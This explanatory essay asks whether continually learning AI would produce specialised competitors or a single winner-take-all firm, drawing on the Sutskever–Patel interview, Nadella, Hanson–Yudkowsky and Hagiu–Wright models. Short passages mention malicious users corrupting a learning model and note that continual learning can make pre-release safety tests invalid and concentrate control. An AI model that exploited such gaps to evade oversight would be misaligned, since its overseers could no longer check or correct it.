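# Whether continually learning AI would produce specialized competitors or a winner-take-all market

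## What a continually learning AI is and how its market could divide

Continual learning is the lasting improvement of an AI system from its own experience after release, without full retraining. People learn this way. A new claims clerk who is slow in the first month is quick by the sixth, without going back to school. Most of the AI models that businesses rent in 2026 cannot do the same. A developer that solved this problem could sell an AI worker that starts out knowing little about a job and becomes good at it by doing it. Some people expect that many firms would then share the economy, each strong in the field where its systems had worked. Others expect a winner-take-all market, in which one firm ends up with nearly all the sales or profit.

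### How models work on the job today

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network gives useful outputs. They store what the model has learned. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from Transformer, describes how the weights stay fixed after release. Telling the model that it did well or badly does not change them.

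Developers don't let models learn from every user's reactions, partly as a precaution. Malicious users could easily corrupt such a model, and even well-meaning ones would gradually erode its original training. The loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new ones is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore change the weights in large batches before release, and customers benefit when the next version comes out. Developers can continue training an existing model and mix in some older data to limit forgetting, so Transformer slightly overstates the process when it describes such an update as retraining on all the old data plus the new. With either method, the model learns in the developer's data centre, and the developer decides when.

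Developers have to find other ways to give the model what a worker would pick up in the office. With stored notes, the simplest method, the software saves facts from earlier chats in a separate database and gives them to the model when they seem relevant. Retrieval does the same with a company's documents or the web. Developers have also lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold about two million tokens (fragments of words), or some 25 novels. A developer or customer can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. The file takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. Adapters work well for modest adjustments but poorly for large changes of skill.

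An insurer might start by giving a model one page of instructions for handling claims. After a year of corrections, the instructions might be eighty pages long, and the model reads them all again for every claim. It may handle claims much better by then, but all of the improvement is in those pages. If someone deleted them, the insurer would have to start over.

People disagree about how much this matters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called the lack of continual learning a huge problem that will take more than a few years to solve. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks developers need only keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. Whichever of them is right, where the learning is stored also affects the market. Notes are text, so a customer can keep them and give them to a different supplier's model. Weights usually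 stay on the servers of the company that trained them when a customer leaves.

Researchers have built systems whose weights change during use. Google's Titans design pairs a frozen main model with a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. In Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, some layers adapt immediately while others change slowly to preserve what the model has already learned. Google's test model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion weights, roughly a thousandth of the number estimated for the company's commercial Gemini 3 Pro. Google found that HOPE forgot less but did not test whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the work was not a breakthrough.

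### The learner in question, and what exists of it

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build one product, a safe AI system more capable than people. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared the AI he would release to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a quick and eager student who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

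The comparison changes what "superintelligence" means. OpenAI's charter, as Patel paraphrased it, imagines a finished system that can do every job a person can. Sutskever accepted Patel's restatement of his idea as a mind that can *learn* to do every job, and that joins an organisation as a human worker would, with a period of trial and error at the start. He pointed out that people don't have general intelligence in the finished sense either; they have a foundation of skills and learn the rest. If he is right, two rival developers might release very similar systems on the same day, and most of the later differences between them would come from where each had worked.

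Nobody outside the company has seen such a student. According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, Safe Superintelligence had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in its 29 months up to 14 November 2026, and news coverage up to 4 December 2026 shows no release since. FutureSearch put the chance of any such release before the new year at 5%. This is consistent with the founders' plan, as Fortune (2024) reported that they promised at the start to avoid distraction by "product cycles". Lack of money does not explain the absence of releases. The company has raised about $8 billion in total, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, and a joint announcement with NVIDIA (2026) in July promised it ten times its previous computing power.

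In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) relayed an investor's claim that SSI's first model was days away, along with speculation that its weights would update in real time as it read a document. The model did not launch in that time. Sutskever told Patel he expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. He also said that nobody yet knows how to build the system he has in mind.

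Other companies sell more limited products that improve with use. At the start of December 2026, the closest to a continually learning AI is probably a service from Trajectory, a startup of 18 people. According to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, a business takes an open-source model (one whose weights anybody may download), connects it to its own applications and collects feedback on the results, and Trajectory retrains the model on that feedback. Its clients include Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, and Rogo, which sells AI in finance. Use does change the model's weights here, but through training in which people set the criteria, and for one client's specialised tasks. This is far short of an AI that could learn to be a doctor as a student can.

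Noeri, which announced $110 million of funding in November, advertises AI that "learns on the job". Most of the learning Inc. Russia describes happens outside the weights. The system studies its errors, rewrites its instructions and changes the order in which it calls its tools. It also retrains individual models where necessary, and passes proposed changes to the customer's staff for approval. Noeri has not disclosed its revenue or number of paying customers, or presented an independent comparison of its results. Devotion AI Labs does not change the large model. Its software learns how an organisation works and refines each prompt before sending it to whichever frontier model (one of the most capable on the market) the customer uses, according to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026).

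### Copying and pooling

An AI worker differs from a human worker in two ways that affect the market, and the two are easy to confuse.

The simpler one is copying. Once a developer's system has learned radiology, the developer can duplicate the file and start as many radiologists as it has computers for, whereas a hospital that wants a second excellent radiologist must find another person and wait years. Each running copy of a model, doing its own task, is called an instance. Developers already copy models routinely, which is how millions of people can use the same few models at once, and copying would work the same way on a continual learner.

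Pooling means combining what separate instances have learned so that all of them can use it. If one instance spends a year in radiology, another in tax, and a third in a car factory, the pooled system can do all three jobs. Patel thought that pooling might be enough to produce something functionally superintelligent, even if the system never improved its own design, because a single model would hold every skill in the economy and humans cannot merge their minds.

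Combining what different instances have learned is much harder than copying one instance. It is fairly easy when the skills are stored as notes. The radiology instance can read the tax instance's file, provided the customers permit it and the combined file is not too long to be useful. When the skills are stored in weights, each instance has changed the same starting weights in its own way, so someone has to find a single set of weights that keeps both skills. How well that works has to be tested. Making more copies also has limits. When Patel asked Sutskever what could be gained from many copies of him, Sutskever answered that the returns would diminish, because research needs people who think differently. Identical instances would have little to learn from each other until their jobs had made them different.

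### Four ways the market could divide

Below, a generalist is a model or firm that serves many fields, and a specialist is a model or firm that concentrates on one. If continual learners arrive, the market for them could settle into any of four arrangements.

1. One generalist serves nearly every occupation. The same company's system drafts the contracts, keeps the books and reads the X-rays.
2. A few generalists compete. Three companies each sell a system that can do all of those jobs, and a hospital chooses among them on price.
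3. Different firms lead in different fields. One company is best at litigation and another at running clinical trials, and neither troubles to learn the other's trade.
4. Customers keep the learning, and model developers become interchangeable suppliers. An insurer owns what its AI has learned about its claims and swaps the model underneath when a cheaper one appears.

Sutskever expects specialists, while Patel, in questioning him, presses the case for a single generalist. Devotion and Noeri are selling the arrangement in which customers keep what the AI learns. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* promises businesses AIs that "remain entirely yours". Startups' preference for this arrangement is weak evidence that it will prevail. A company without its own frontier model has to sell something that works around or on top of other companies' models, and the natural pitch is to promise customers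 that they will own the result.

The arrangements are also hard to separate in practice. Harvey retrains open-source models on its own feedback, which keeps its learning away from the large model developers. It looks to them like a customer that has become independent, but to a law firm that rents its product, Harvey is a specialist and may be the one that holds the learning.

A market of specialists can be less competitive than a market of generalists. Suppose the economy has ten fields of equal size and ten AI companies, each the only seller in one field. No company has more than a tenth of total sales, so the market looks competitive, but every customer faces a monopolist. If three generalists competed in all ten fields instead, there would be fewer companies, but every customer would have three offers. The total number of surviving companies is therefore a poor measure of competition,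 and it is more useful to count how many a buyer in a given field could actually turn to.

### What depends on the answer

First, the market's structure affects how much profit developers make. Suppose a continually learning AI costs $5,000 a year to run and does work for which a company now pays $100,000 a year (both figures are hypothetical). A developer with no rival can charge close to $100,000 and keep about $95,000. Two or three developers with equally good systems would tend to push each other's prices down towards $5,000, and most of the $95,000 would then go to the customer or the customer's own customers. A specialist with no rival in its field can also charge close to $100,000 for such work, but only in a smaller part of the economy. Where customers hold the learning themselves, the developer sells something close to a commodity and earns little above its costs.

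The other stake is control over the most capable systems. If a single generalist did most of the economy's work, the managers of one company, or the government with authority over it, would decide what that system was allowed to do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late November 2026, OpenAI supports an industry in which many companies can succeed and opposes a race with a "sole winner", arguing that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI could itself become the sole winner, so the statement is better evidence of what it wants regulators to hear than of what it would do with a decisive lead. Noeri also has a commercial reason for its warning about one superintelligence "owned by a few", whose blind spots everyone else would inherit. The worry does not depend on either company's motives, though. Sutskever, who stands to gain if his own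 company builds the most powerful system first, told Patel that the whole problem with advanced AI is its power and that some cap on the most powerful systems would help.

Continual learning makes AI harder to control because a model can change after it has been tested. Regulators and developers test a model before release, assuming that people will use the version they tested. Yejin Choi, who later co-founded Noeri, pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that a system that keeps learning after release breaks that assumption, so earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. Whoever runs the system then has to keep testing it. That duty would fall on one company if a single generalist won the market, but if customers owned the learning, it would fall on thousands of insurers, hospitals and law firms, few of which have ever tested an AI model.

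## The two arguments and their premises

Sutskever and Patel set out both forecasts in about seven minutes, late in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published on 25 November 2025. Neither persuaded the other. They were talking quickly, and each left out steps that his conclusion needs.

### What they said

Patel asked what the industry would look like before anyone had an AI that could learn as well as a person. Sutskever expected the current approach to stall, with all the companies looking much alike. He thought they might still have enormous revenue, though perhaps not profits, because each would have to work hard to set itself apart. He also expected them to converge later, mostly in their alignment strategies (the ways they try to give a powerful system good aims), but probably in their technical approaches too.

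To converge on technique, rivals would have to work out what the leader had done. Patel suggested that they would learn this from the leader's product. Sutskever thought the method would stay unclear, but that rivals would know something different was possible and start looking for it.

Patel then asked why the gains would spread. By default, he said, the company with the learner would collect them, because its model would hold the skills it was learning in the world. Sutskever first answered that when one AI company has made an advance, another has scrambled to produce something similar, and their competition has pushed prices down. He expected this to happen again, with the newcomers competing by specializing, as he thought both firms and species do. One company's AI would be much better at some complicated area of the economy, a second company's at another area, and a third's at litigation.

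Patel objected that a human-like learner can learn anything, so it need not stay in a niche. Sutskever agreed that it could leave, but said that by then each company would have "accumulated learning" that took a great deal of computing and experience to acquire, and a rival would say, "I don't want to start learning what you've learned."

Patel replied that this works only if many companies get the learner at the same time. A company that got it first could have an instance learn every job in the economy, which he thought was manageable. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but kept his forecast. He cited the old joke that theory and practice differ only in practice, and said he had a strong intuition that events would go the other way.

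Sutskever's intuition deserves some weight on what a laboratory can build but less on how markets divide, and he never explained why practice would depart from theory here. Other parts of the interview give his view a little support. He thought several very powerful AIs would most likely appear at roughly the same time, which would remove the head start in Patel's scenario. He also said that when AI agents work on a shared problem, an agent that sees others taking one approach has a reason to try something else. Companies choosing a field might behave the same way.

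His two market predictions are still in tension. Rivals who copy an advance and push its price down sell nearly the same product, while a company alone in its niche faces no such pressure on its prices. Both predictions can come true if companies copy the AI that learns and then specialize in what it learns. An AI that learns quickly but has no experience would then be cheap to hire from any of them, and one with experience in litigation would be expensive.

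### The case for a single winner

With the missing steps filled in, Patel's case has five premises.

1. Parallel learning: one company can have its instances learn many different jobs at the same time.
2. Pooling: the company can combine what those instances learn.
3. Access to every job: employers in nearly every field take the instances on and let the company keep what they learn.
4. A data feedback loop: the improved product wins more work, and the additional work improves it further.
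5. Slow imitation: rivals cannot match the learner, or what it has learned, before the lead becomes decisive.

Pooling is the least necessary of these premises, although Patel puts it at the centre of his argument. A company could win every field without it by keeping hundreds of separate instances, each expert in one job, and copying whichever one a customer wanted to hire. Patel needs pooling for his stronger claim that one model would hold every skill. The company would also need it to combine the experience of a thousand instances working as accountants, since copying the best one would leave out what the other 999 had learned.

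The company also might not need the feedback loop if it had a long enough head start. If learning each job is expensive and the first company's AI has already learned them all, rivals may stay away even if that AI never improves again.

The winner-take-all argument depends more on access to customers' work. If hospitals and banks refused to let an outside company learn from their work, somebody else could lead in medicine and finance, and the winner would no longer have nearly all the sales. Noeri, the startup that promises customers AIs of their own, is counting on something like this. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes its aim as a world in which the most capable models depend on the proprietary data of separate organisations. Specialists would survive there because they had data nobody else could get, whether or not learning was expensive.

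The winner-take-all argument depends on imitation being slow, and rivals could imitate either the learner or its experience. They might reproduce the learner in three months and still need years to give it the same experience. They might also copy the experience itself, for example by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. If such copying were quick and good enough, it wouldn't matter how many jobs the leader had learned first.

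### The case for specialists

Sutskever's case has four premises on its face.

1. Costly learning: becoming excellent in a field takes a great deal of computing and experience.
2. Little transfer: excellence in one field does not make the next one much cheaper to learn.
3. Near-simultaneous starts: several companies have comparable learners before any of them has covered most fields.
4. Unwillingness to repeat the cost: a company that finds a field taken prefers to learn a different one.

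The reluctance to repeat the cost makes economic sense. Suppose, using invented figures, that learning litigation costs $2 billion and that the only company to have done so earns $500 million a year above its running costs. It recovers its money in four years. If a second company spends $2 billion to build an equally good litigator, the two will compete on price. If prices fall to running costs, the second company never recovers its money and would have done better to choose a field nobody had taken. If price competition were less severe, or the products differed enough for customers to prefer one or the other, entering might still be profitable, and several companies could end up sharing the field.

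However, the same reasoning applies to a single winner. If one company has already learned litigation, accounting and every other field, rivals have as much reason to stay out of all of them as they would have to stay out of one. When learning is expensive and rivals stay away, the advantage goes to whoever learns a field first, whether that is one company in every field or a different company in each.

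Patel saw that the outcome depends on whether companies start at nearly the same time, but near-simultaneous starts do not guarantee specialists. Several rich companies could each pay to learn every field at once, leaving customers to choose among generalists. Sutskever's argument also needs the unstated premise that something stops a company from learning most fields before others claim them. The limit could be money, access to workplaces or managers' attention. Without such a limit, he has explained why a company would hesitate to enter an occupied field, but not why it would have left that field open.

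The premise that little transfers between fields is also awkward for Sutskever in particular, because it fits the models he criticises better than the one he hopes to build. Earlier in the interview he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He said that today's models are like the first student, only more so, and that the great unsolved problem is to make them generalize as people do. A company that solved it would have a model like the second student, which would carry over more from one field to the next and need less training to enter each.

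### How long it would take to learn every job

Patel claims that one company could cover every job. The experience this would take can be estimated from the number of jobs and the time needed to learn each one. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists 1,016 occupational titles and collects detailed data on 923 of them. As a starting figure for the time per job, Patel guessed that new employees at Sutskever's company become productive, on balance, after about six months. An instance-year is the experience one instance of the AI gains by working for one year.

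| What counts as one job | Number | Instance-years at six months each |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations with detailed O*NET data | 923 | 461.5 |
| All O*NET occupational titles | 1,016 | 508 |
| Job titles within those occupations | 56,495 | about 28,250 |

A single instance that learned the 923 occupations one after another would need more than 460 years. If 923 instances learned one each, they would all finish in six months. The total experience is the same, but a company that used parallel instances would be ready before a rival a year behind had started. The last row overstates the variety of work, because many job titles are different names for the same job. Even for that row, enough instances working in parallel would finish in six months.

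Computing power for the copies does not look like a serious obstacle. Instances that have each changed their own weights would cost more to run than today's, which mostly share the same weights. On the pessimistic assumption that each instance needs eight high-end chips to itself, the 923 instances would need 7,384 chips. Microsoft is building several data centres with hundreds of thousands of such chips each, according to Patel's *Satya Nadella*, an interview with its chief executive, also from November 2025. Learning might take far more computing than ordinary work. If it took a hundred times as much, the instances would need about 740,000 chips, enough to fill more than one large data centre. Few companies could afford that, and Sutskever's point about cost would begin to matter, but more as a limit on how many generalists there could be than as a reason for one company to stop at litigation.

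The six months are more doubtful, because Patel was talking about people whom a leading AI company had chosen to hire after all their schooling. O*NET OnLine's *Job Zones* sorts occupations by the preparation they require. The simplest jobs require between a few days and a year of on-the-job training. An electrician needs three or four years of apprenticeship or several years of vocational training. A surgeon needs four years of college and then five to seven years of specialized medical training. When instances learn in parallel, learning all the jobs takes as long as learning the slowest one, so the company might have competent rental clerks within weeks but no competent surgeon for years.

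A model that has already read the textbooks could skip part of this. If pooling works, more copies could shorten the rest, because ten instances can see ten times as many patients in a month. But adding copies doesn't make outcomes arrive sooner. It takes ten years to find out whether a new hip lasts ten years. Many jobs also need a body. O*NET's occupations include dishwashers, barbers and landscapers, and software would need a good enough robot to learn those jobs by doing them.

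The company would also need 923 real positions, with employers willing to tolerate a beginner and point out its mistakes. Even then, an AI would not learn a whole occupation from one position. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook problem and said it would be easy to train a model to solve it. Patel thought this missed the difficulty, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many small tasks of its own, and nobody will build a separate training process for every one.

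An instance that spent six months in one laboratory would learn some skills useful in any laboratory and others useful only in that one. The proportion affects both forecasts. If most of the skills are general, one placement in an occupation would teach the developer much of what it needs to serve other employers in that occupation. If most are local, the developer has to learn again at every employer, and its earlier experience gives it little advantage over a rival. The customer's own records and habits would then be worth more than the developer's accumulated learning.

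Overlap between occupations matters in the same way. O*NET OnLine's *O*NET Overview* counts more than 19,000 task statements, about 20 for each occupation with detailed data, and links them to just over 2,000 detailed work activities. Tasks in different jobs can therefore fall under the same activity. This is only weak evidence that total learning costs might be well below 923 times the cost of one occupation, because a shared label doesn't prove that practice in one job improves performance in another.

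### Nadella's reply

Dwarkesh Patel had asked Satya Nadella a similar question in an earlier interview. He asked whether Microsoft could still swap one supplier's model for another's if copies of one company's model learned every job and merged what they learned. Nadella said that if a single model were the only one in wide use, saw all the data and learned continuously, it would be "game set match" and everyone else could close down. He did not believe those conditions would hold.

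His evidence was that customers used several models for coding, and that market was becoming less dominated by one model. He also pointed to databases. People had long asked whether one database could serve every purpose, and companies still run different kinds for different purposes. This is weak evidence about continual learners, because the models he was talking about did not learn from each customer's work. We can't infer from their competition what would happen if having more customers made a model more skilled than its rivals.

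Nadella expected continual learning to favour the company with the most data flowing through its model, but he doubted that one company would have this advantage in every field, country and kind of customer at once. He gave no detailed reason, but different laws and languages could plausibly keep some markets separate. If he is right, there could be several winners, with one company dominating radiology in the United States and another dominating tax advice in Germany, for example.

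He also argued that the industry's commercial structure would force people to specialize. A model company that wants other businesses to build products on its model cannot also take over all of their markets, because they would stop building on it. He largely meant specializing by layer, with some companies strong in data centres, others in models and others in the software around a model, whereas Sutskever meant specializing by line of work, such as litigation. The argument also weakens as the model improves. A company whose AI could do nearly every job might decide that it no longer needed outside businesses to find uses for it.

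Earlier in the conversation, Nadella had raised another danger for the leader, which he called the winner's curse. He said a model company may do all the hard research and then find itself "one copy away" from selling a commodity. Somebody with good data and good software around the model could train an open model on that data and stop paying the leader. Nadella acknowledged that one could also argue the opposite, and Dylan Patel, the second interviewer and founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, did so. Patel said that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen during the year from well below 40% to above 60%, even though more open models were available than ever.

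The winner's curse applies more clearly to a model's ability to learn than to what it has learned. Rivals who matched that ability would still lack the experience the leader's model had gained, for example by working as a radiologist. That experience would stay on the leader's servers unless rivals could distil it from the model's answers or the hospitals owned what it had learned. Nadella also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Microsoft rents out computing for many companies' models, had rights to use OpenAI's for seven more years, and would be in a much weaker position if only one model were worth running.

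### Patel's case against a runaway lead

One week after the Sutskever interview, Patel published the December essay, which argued against the winner-take-all outcome he had just been defending. He still agreed with Nadella that if a complete solution to continual learning appeared suddenly, its owner would win, but he expected the solution to arrive in stages.

Patel compared this to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In 2020 GPT-3 showed how powerful this ability could be, and developers were still improving it five years later. Patel thought that laboratories would probably release an early form of continual learning in 2026 and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful. He had said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier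 than it seemed, according to Transformer. But an early solution would not by itself favour a single winner, because if the problem was easy for one laboratory, it would probably be easy for the others.

Patel also expected that people would play with the new feature and see how it worked, and that other laboratories would soon copy it and improve it slightly. Sutskever had told him the week before that the method would not be clear from the product. They agree that rivals will imitate the leader but disagree about how much rivals will have to rediscover, which could delay them by months or years. If an instance needs six months to become useful in a typical job, a three-month delay is a nuisance to rivals, while a three-year delay gives the leader time to enter most fields alone.

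Patel also expected diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, he wrote, and the next 1,000 less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that all the others had missed, and guessed that improvement might follow a power law in the number of instances, so that each further gain requires multiplying their number. For example, if 1,000 instances bring the error rate to 8% and every tenfold increase halves it, then 10,000 bring it to 4%, 100,000 to 2% and a million to 1%. A company with a tenth of the leader's instances would always have twice the leader's error rate. But the gap would shrink from four percentage points to one as both grew, and at some point many customers would choose the smaller company's product if it were cheaper.

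This is a good reason to doubt that a lead in consulting would keep widening, but it doesn't address Patel's point to Sutskever about breadth. Even if the millionth instance to work as a consultant learns almost nothing, the first to work as a patent examiner learns a lot, and a company could keep placing instances in new occupations until none were left.

Patel's last argument was that he saw little sign of competition being weakened by earlier advantages that people had expected to be self-reinforcing, such as users' engagement with chatbots and synthetic data (training data that models generate). The three leading companies kept changing places, and others were not far behind. He suspected that each advance was spreading through staff hired by rivals, rumours or reverse engineering, but he didn't claim to know which.

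Patel still expected that within a decade or two there would be billions of human-like intelligences able to copy and merge what they had learned. He relayed a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge that agents might do their jobs and bring their learning back to a central "hive mind" model, which would distil it in batches. The agents could be quite specialized. The market would then consist of specialist models with one generalist company behind them, so even if specialist models seem to work better, we could not infer from that how many companies will survive.

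A reader who commented on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* raised two objections, one of them to the essay's premise that continual learning will arrive gradually. The reader argued that even if models remain poor learners for now, they might speed up AI research enough to fit the remaining 5 to 15 years of work into 1 to 3. Progress could then start in small steps and end in a large one, giving the leader more of a head start than Patel allowed.

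The reader also asked Patel to consider how fast all the copies could learn together, rather than how fast a single agent could. Together they might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to become good at something and still learn faster, because tens of thousands of them would be gathering it. At that ratio, a job that takes a person six months to learn would require 500 years of combined experience. Ten thousand copies could gather that in about 18 days, if 10,000 suitable positions existed and the lessons could be learned in any order.

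The reader was right that copies that learn slowly can learn fast as a collective, but a collective that had to learn everything would need far more time or far more copies. Learning 923 occupations at 500 instance-years each would take 461,500 instance-years, which would keep the same 10,000 copies busy for 46 years. To finish in six months, the company would need 923,000 copies. The reader also named a skill that this method could not teach, winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars. Running a central bank through a financial crisis has the same problem. In work of that kind, a company with a million copies would have little advantage over one with a hundred.

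### An older version of the dispute

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, debated a related question in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI could become good enough at improving itself to outgrow the rest of the world, perhaps very quickly. The project would use the AI's improvements in its next round of research and would not need to trade them with anybody. Hanson thought this unlikely because, in his view, most ability comes from a very large stock of knowledge and small innovations that no single group could build alone. He expected projects that shared or traded their knowledge and innovations to do better than one that kept to itself.

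The system that Patel described to Sutskever combines parts of both arguments. As Hanson would expect, it does not have to redesign itself, and its strength comes from a large amount of ordinary working knowledge. But Hanson assumed that this knowledge would be spread over many organisations, which would have to deal with one another to use it. If one company could place its instances in all of those organisations and pool what they learned, it could gather the knowledge without sharing any of its own. It could then reach something like Yudkowsky's result by accumulating working knowledge.

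## Economic models of firms that learn from their customers

Sutskever and Patel disagreed partly about how well a firm's experience protects it from competitors. Economists have studied this question since at least the 1980s, first for manufacturers whose costs fall as they produce more, and later for products that improve with use, such as a map app whose traffic predictions get better with every driver. Their models apply to any product whose value rises with the number of customers its maker has already served. That could include an AI that learns whole occupations, although the economists did not have one in mind.

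### Two firms and a learning curve

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models competition between an incumbent and an entrant. The version published in the RAND Journal of Economics (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) adds privacy rules and acquisitions to the analysis.

The two firms sell competing products over infinitely many periods and have the same cost per unit. In each period they set their prices, and every customer buys one unit from whichever firm offers the better deal.

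A product's value to a customer has two parts. The standalone value, $s$, is what the product would be worth if the firm had no experience. The learning function, $f(N)$, is the value added by what the firm has learned over the $N$ periods in which it has made sales. Once $N$ reaches a bound, $\bar N$, the firm learns nothing useful from further customers. For a continually learning AI, $s$ would be its quality when first deployed, and $f$ would be the value added by what it had learned since then.

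All customers are alike, so in any period one firm sells to everybody. Only that firm moves one step along its learning curve. Both firms know this and plan ahead, valuing a profit made next period at a fraction $\delta$ of the same profit made now. Either may sell below cost for a while, because winning brings it experience and denies that experience to its rival.

Hagiu and Wright solve the game backwards. They start from the point at which neither firm has anything left to learn, where the better product simply wins in every period. One step earlier, each firm can work out what winning would be worth and therefore how large a loss it would accept to win. Repeating this all the way back gives their Proposition 1. The entrant wins now and in every later period if its standalone advantage, $s_E - s_I$, is at least $\Delta$, and otherwise the incumbent wins for ever:

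$$\Delta(N_I,N_E)=(1-\delta)\left[\sum_{j=0}^{\bar N_I-N_I}\delta^j f_I(N_I+j)-\sum_{j=0}^{\bar N_E-N_E}\delta^j f_E(N_E+j)\right]+\delta^{\bar N_I-N_I+1}f_I(\bar N_I)-\delta^{\bar N_E-N_E+1}f_E(\bar N_E)$$

$\Delta$ is the difference between two averages, one for the incumbent and one for the entrant. Each is the average value that learning would add to the firm's product if that firm won every period from now on, with early periods counting for more. The sums cover the periods in which a firm is still learning, and the last two terms cover all the periods after it has stopped.

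The firm that would create more value over the whole future wins, even if its product is worse today. This outcome is efficient, but customers may get little of the value, because the winner has to offer them only slightly more than the loser could.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose learning adds one unit of value per period up to a cap, $\delta$ is 0.9, the incumbent has reached the cap, and the entrant has no experience.

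With a cap of 2, the incumbent's learning is worth 2 in every period. If the entrant kept winning, its learning would be worth nothing in the first period, 1 in the second and 2 from then on. The discounted average is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, because the first unit arrives one period late and the second arrives two periods late. The entrant therefore needs a standalone advantage of 2 − 1.71 = 0.29.

An entrant with an advantage of 0.3 starts with a product that is worse by 1.7. It sells at 1.7 below cost in the first period and 0.7 below cost in the second, and can charge 0.3 above cost in every later period. In today's money, it loses 2.33 per customer and then earns 2.43, so entry is barely profitable, and it would be unprofitable with an advantage of 0.28.

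If the cap is 10, the same calculation gives a cutoff of 4.14. Even an entrant with an advantage of 4.2 would have to sell below cost for six periods and lose a total of 19.8 per customer before discounting, compared with 2.4 in the earlier case.

| Case | Incumbent's average | Entrant's average | Advantage the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 2 | 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| Cap of 10 | 10 | 5.86 | 4.14 |
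| Cap of 10, with steps that take a month instead of a year | 10 | 9.53 | 0.47 |
| Cap of 10, but the entrant learns two units per period, up to 20 | 10 | 11.72 | −1.72 |

A firm's lead is safer the longer it can keep learning from its customers, because rivals can catch up once its learning levels off. Patel guessed that the millionth AI consultant would learn almost nothing that the others had missed. If he is right, learning in consulting levels off early, and an experienced firm would have little protection once a rival had deployed a few thousand AI consultants of its own.

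The monthly case is especially relevant to continual learners. The yearly discount rate and the number of steps are the same, but the entrant completes the ten steps in ten months instead of ten years. Because it carries its losses for a much shorter time, the advantage it needs falls by almost nine-tenths. A leader can therefore have little protection even in a field with a great deal to learn, if everyone's AI learns it quickly.

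In the last row, the entrant wins despite having no experience, and its standalone product could be as much as 1.72 worse than the incumbent's. It would draw level after five periods and keep improving after the incumbent had stopped. More generally, Hagiu and Wright prove that if the entrant's ceiling is higher than the incumbent's, a sufficiently patient entrant has the overall advantage however far behind it starts. This would favor a laboratory that entered late with a model that could learn more from its customers.

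The entrant still has to pay for those five periods. If the two products had equal standalone value, it would lose 30 units per customer before it broke even. The model assumes both firms have perfect information, so everybody knows in advance how good each will become. Investors in an AI company don't know this, and many would refuse to fund years of losses based on a learning curve nobody had yet observed, so real market leaders are probably somewhat safer than the formula implies.

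An incumbent's advantage also depends on the shape of the learning curve. Learning often starts slowly, because a system needs a minimum amount of data before it can do anything useful. If the first five periods of experience add nothing and the next two add one unit each, an incumbent with two periods of experience has an advantage of 0.24 over an entrant with none. If a new technique then saves both firms two periods, the advantage rises to 0.29, because the useful part of the incumbent's lead arrives sooner. Once both firms are on the rising part of the curve, a similar shortcut reduces the leader's advantage. In the example with a cap of 10, an incumbent with five periods of experience has an advantage of 0.99 over an entrant with three. If both firms gain three more periods, it drops to 0.61. A better learning method that every laboratory adopts could therefore widen or narrow a leader's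 advantage, depending on how far the AIs have progressed in that field.

### Learning from everybody and learning from each customer

A firm can learn from all its customers and improve the product for all of them, which Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning. With within-user learning, a customer's own use improves the product for that customer only, as when a smart thermostat learns one household's habits. An AI worker would do some of both. It might learn from a thousand insurers how to spot a forged invoice, and from one insurer which manager has to approve a large payment.

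Hagiu and Wright find that the cutoff is the same for both kinds of learning, except that under within-user learning $N$ is the number of periods in which a firm has served one particular customer. This could divide the market, because firms compete for each customer separately. Suppose ten developers sell equally good AI systems, and each has served a different group of hospitals for two years. Under pure within-user learning, each developer would tend to keep its own hospitals, and a lead at one hospital would not help it win another. With across-user learning, the developer with the most experience would have the advantage at every hospital.

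The profits differ even for a single customer. In the earlier example with a cap of 2, suppose the standalone products are equal. Under across-user learning, one small customer who leaves teaches the entrant almost nothing, so the customer compares only the products as they are today. The incumbent's is better by 2, so it can charge 2 above cost in every period, for a discounted total of 20. Under within-user learning, a customer who leaves starts training the entrant's product to suit them. They give up 2 units in the first period, 1 in the second, and nothing after that. Their discounted loss is 2.9, which is the most the incumbent can earn from them over all future periods.

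This calculation relies on customers who think ahead. If they considered only the current period, the incumbent could charge as much as under across-user learning. In the across-user case, the calculation also relies on each customer being too small to affect competition on its own. A national hospital chain might give a new developer enough experience to compete everywhere, and could demand a large discount from the incumbent for not switching.

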